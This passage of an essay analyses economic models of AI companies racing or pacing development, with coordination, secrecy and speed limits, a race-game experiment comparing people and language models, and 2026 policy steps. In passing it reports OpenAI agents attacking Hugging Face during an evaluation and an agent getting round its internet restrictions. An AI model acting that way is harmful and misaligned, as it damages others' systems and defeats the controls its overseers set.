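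Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. When firms immediately see each other's moves, neither goes past the point where a firm would want to stop if its rival had stopped. The risk they take before stopping depends on how much a firm gains by being ahead. In one example, two firms divide a market. If each gets half regardless of its technology, the formulas imply that they stop when there is a 22 per cent chance that disaster has already struck. If a firm one unit of progress ahead gets 73 per cent, they may not stop until that chance is 78 per cent.

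The result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems stayed dangerous, a firm would bear that risk whether or not it stopped, so even a severe danger would give it no reason to stop unless the danger was rising.

### Slow news and mistrust

A firm that stops before its rival notices is in a bad position. It falls further behind every month, and the disaster can still happen. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. For a simple case with constant rates, *Racing to Ruin* gives a formula that can be rearranged as

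longest average delay = (λ − α + β) ÷ (rα)

Here λ is the yearly rate of disaster, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the discount rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the limit is 15 years, so almost any inspection would be quick enough. But λ = 1 means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the limit is under ten months. Quick inspection matters more when the technology is less dangerous or the firms are more impatient.

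Even when news arrives fast enough to rule out an endless race, both firms may keep racing for a while because each would rather the other stopped first. The faster news arrives, the less a firm gains by continuing, and the sooner one of them stops.

Mistrust does more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a government that considered the danger a hoax would behave in the same way. With their illustrative values and an average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

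| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may both stop at once, or both race until disaster, depending on what each expects |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms probably stop. At 50%, the chance that they race until disaster is at most 4.4% |

These thresholds are low only because the example assumes such extreme danger. With the milder values that gave a limit of ten months, and news that takes three months on average, the middle zone disappears and each firm must be about two-thirds sure that the other will hold back.

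An inspection scheme that is only moderately fast could undermine an agreement that would have held without it. If a firm would soon learn whether its rival had stopped on the agreed date, it loses little by waiting to find out before stopping itself, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Suppose, with the original values, that each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. They can both stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, but not if it takes one year. Once it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow so quickly.

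### When firms can slow down and speed up again

Real pauses are rarely permanent, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like, anywhere from zero to full speed. Safety research and institutions also advance, at a fixed rate below the firms' maximum speed. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what safety research and institutions can handle, and there is no risk otherwise.

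The model compares racing with pacing. A pacing firm that is ahead usually waits while the other catches up, and then they go on side by side at the speed of safety. Which of these strategies can last depends on the yearly risk from outrunning safety. When that risk is constant, it has two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

where g is the speed of safety as a share of full speed, and α and β have the same meaning as before. Suppose that α is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

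| Yearly risk if safety moves at half of full speed | Yearly risk if it moves at nine-tenths | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Below 1% | Racing |
| 5% to 30% | 1% to 6% | Either |
| Above 30% | Above 6% | Pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster, so diplomacy between them would only lead them to agree to race. But they count only their own profits, and in this example they would accept a 4 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that might kill a great many other people. The model is therefore a poor argument for leaving the decision to the firms when the risk looks modest.

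Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each should race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a slightly more advanced firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, then has to start racing again without its lead. It ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. The firm therefore loses little by testing whether its rival will slow down too, though this result comes from a single set of numbers chosen for the example.

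Above the upper cutoff, a project does better by slowing down for a time, even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

Timing also matters. If AI is already far beyond what safety can handle when the firms begin, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long and is so dangerous that even a firm following the pacing strategy keeps racing.

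### Keeping new models secret

So far both firms could see everything. Suppose instead that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, and that each firm goes back to racing as soon as it sees that the other has cheated. A firm that cheats by going at full speed while its rival moves at half speed gains a lead of three months of progress in six months of secrecy, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts racing again.

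Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle zone pacing holds only if the hidden period is short enough. With the numbers from the last table, safety at half of full speed and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, their formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk from outrunning safety | Longest secrecy that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 6% | 3 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 30% or more | No limit |

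Companies appear to keep new models internal for weeks to months. Under these invented numbers, keeping them internal that long would make an agreement fail only if the risk were barely high enough to justify one.

The model probably understates the harm of secrecy in two ways. First, a hidden AI system in the model creates no danger until its owner deploys it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Second, the maximum speed is fixed, so a hidden system can't help build the next one. In an intelligence explosion, three months of secret progress could be worth far more at the end of the agreement than at the beginning.

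Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the hidden period. But companies may withhold details that could help competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. If the companies first agreed on a limit, an evaluator could avoid this problem by telling rivals only whether a company was keeping to it, not how its models worked.

### What a common speed limit would achieve

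The economist Li Gan estimates the effect of such a limit in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding on hidden capability but uses a different model, in which three equal laboratories go through a takeoff. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and a laboratory that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

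When the three laboratories race, each puts half of its computing into capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule set the research share at the level best for all three together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.8 per cent. That chance would fall to 4.1 per cent if they also had to use a quarter of their computing for safety, five times the usual share.

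The common rule lets capability research continue, but with only 0.06 per cent of computing power. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so after 69 months this share is more than a whole laboratory had at the start.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the shared hazard: a laboratory that speeds up endangers all three, but takes account only of its own third of the loss. A laboratory will accept another month of delay if

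V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is how much a month of delay reduces the total hazard, N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With the baseline numbers, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold, the shared hazard for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, the threshold falls to 0.25 points.

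| | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between the catastrophe risk under racing and the risk under a common rule. Removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39 per cent, because the contest and the hazard make each other worse. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent.

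These percentages show what would follow if laboratories raced as fast as Gan assumes, but they aren't evidence that laboratories do. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. Impatience and the shared hazard can't account for all of that speed, so the model attributes the rest to the contest.

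Gan also reports a case with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent. The contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, so the shared hazard accounts for more of it. A common rule is far safer than racing in both cases, but much of that safety comes from a delay of more than four years, which governments may not accept. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, it would lower the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

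### One laboratory's restraint, and publishing everything

If only one of the three laboratories adopted the 0.06 per cent research share, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan puts this reduction at 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if all three adopted it. Under a milder limit of 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 68 per cent if one laboratory adopted it alone, compared with 52 per cent if all three did.

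An 18-point cut is still a lot for one company to achieve. But the company would give up much of its chance of winning the prize, and in the model it would always gain by speeding up again. Its rivals might not slow down at all. If the prize were smaller than in the baseline, a little restraint by one company would lead the others to go slightly faster.

If each laboratory immediately published every capability finding, all three would slow to the coordinated pace. None could get ahead, so the race would end. Each laboratory's research would also advance all three at the same time, so each would weigh the full danger of its own work against the full benefit of finishing sooner.

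This is close to the opposite of the usual fear that openness speeds up a race, but it depends on laboratories publishing everything immediately. A laboratory that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept a private project would again have something to win. The laboratories would need a way to detect secret research, just as they would under a speed limit. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

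### People and language models in a race game

All these results assume that players work out their best strategy. Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race, the one in which participants took more risks when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) describes the game and reports how language models played it.

Two players act as companies. In each round they choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, and a tie splits them. But the winner may lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development multiplied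 by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

These rules make a little carelessness very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one player is unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, the unsafe player wins the whole prize at a risk of less than 7 per cent and can expect about 103 points.

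A simulation of how strategies spread through a population predicts that players will choose unsafe development 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. But when Domingos and Han tested people in those two conditions, they found no clear difference. Across the versions of the experiment, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The best predictor of a person's next move was the opponent's last move. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it fits Fudenberg and Koh's emphasis on what rivals can see of each other.

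Pham and colleagues compared 340 human players with seven language models, using 60 players from each model. The rate of unsafe play was lowest for GPT-5-nano, at 17 per cent, and highest for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, at 83 per cent. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its sequences of moves didn't match those of people. Most models kept to a narrow pattern, while people used a wide range of strategies.

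Small changes to the instructions could reverse a model's behaviour. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20 per cent of the time when it led and 33 per cent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it acted unsafely 63 per cent of the time when it led and 50 per cent when it was last. A sensible-looking move also does not prove that a model understands the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

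So the language models' results are very weak evidence of how laboratories would behave. The human results are more relevant, but the game leaves out the shared hazard. Only the winner can suffer a setback, and the loser keeps its earnings however reckless the winner was. Players therefore have no reason to fear what a rival's AI might do, and that fear is the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The experiment is better evidence about companies that risk their own product failing than about those that risk a catastrophe for everyone.

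### The record of 2026

The AI companies and two governments took several steps in 2026 that might have helped rivals to hold back. The models give reason to ask whether each step limits speed, whether it binds rivals and whether anyone can check it.

| Step | Limits speed? | Binds rivals? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new pause policy (February) | Perhaps, if Anthropic is well ahead | No | Partly, from its risk reports |
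| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | No | No | It asks for tools that would make checking possible |
| Training pauses (August and September) | Yes, for a time | No | Mostly the companies' own word |
| Amodei's essay and the replies (September) | No | No | Partly, through evaluators inside the companies |
| US–China dialogue (September) | No | No | It contains no limit to check |
| White House Accord (September) | No | No | Auditors can, but needn't publish |

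Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped the promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to be more cautious. In Gan's model, a laboratory that pauses alone loses ground and reduces risk modestly, which helps explain the change. The model also suggests that the old promise had some value, provided Anthropic would have kept it.

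According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Employees can't commit their employers to anything, but the tools they asked for are the right thing to have first, because in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models a firm needs to know what its rival is doing before it can safely slow down.

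Amodei's September essay was more ambitious and won support from several rivals, but the firm commitment it produced was narrower. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could reduce how long progress stays hidden, but nobody agreed to slow down.

Some companies stopped for a while. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses show that a leading company can stop under competitive pressure. But each company was responding to its own safety failures and meant to resume when it had fixed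 them, so a rival had no reason to read the pauses as an offer to stop together. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks more like an agreement between rivals. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and lets each company choose its own speed.

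Better safety work could still lower the risk under the accord, but in Gan's model laboratories respond to safer technology by racing faster, which offsets part of the gain. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they do speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. The model doesn't measure how well the auditors or board committees would work, and a committee that delayed dangerous models might slow a company down in practice.

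Axios reported in September that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A working channel could raise trust and spread news faster, both of which matter in *Racing to Ruin*, but the agreement set no limits on either side.

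### Objections to slowing down together

Regular meetings between competitors look like the start of a cartel, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's standard-setting meetings may raise antitrust concerns. American law doesn't forbid all such cooperation. Under the Justice Department's guidance, qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting get a "rule of reason" test, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition.

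Gan's common rule would give customers more computing, unlike a cartel that restricts supply. Their share would rise from 45 to about 95 per cent, with the increase coming from research. Customers would get much more use of existing models but wait much longer for better ones. Gan's analysis doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall. Companies that met to discuss research limits could also discuss prices, but a public authority could remove that opportunity by setting the limit itself.

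Another complaint is that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh mention the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who have warned of this. The danger depends on the kind of limit. If every laboratory has to cut its research by the same proportion, the leader stays in the lead, but if the limit applies only to the most advanced models, as in the pacing strategy, the leader has to wait while the others catch up, so incumbents would gain much less.

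Helping challengers also carries a risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent when two laboratories race, 75 per cent when three do and 81 per cent when four do. If a rule brought more companies to the frontier and then broke down, the danger would therefore be greater than it is now.

The hardest objection is that an agreement between American companies would not bind China. If American laboratories were seven months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in 14 months. Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms, but they think their results may also apply to the two countries. If so, the United States should slow down for a time if the danger is very high, even if China won't, but if the danger is moderate, slowing down makes sense only when China is likely enough to follow.

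Supporters of pacing can reply that those 14 months would be long enough to find out, and that a failed attempt cost the leader very little in Fudenberg and Koh's example. But that example measures the cost in profits. A government that feared permanent domination would consider losing its lead much worse, and would want evidence of Chinese restraint before giving up much of that lead.
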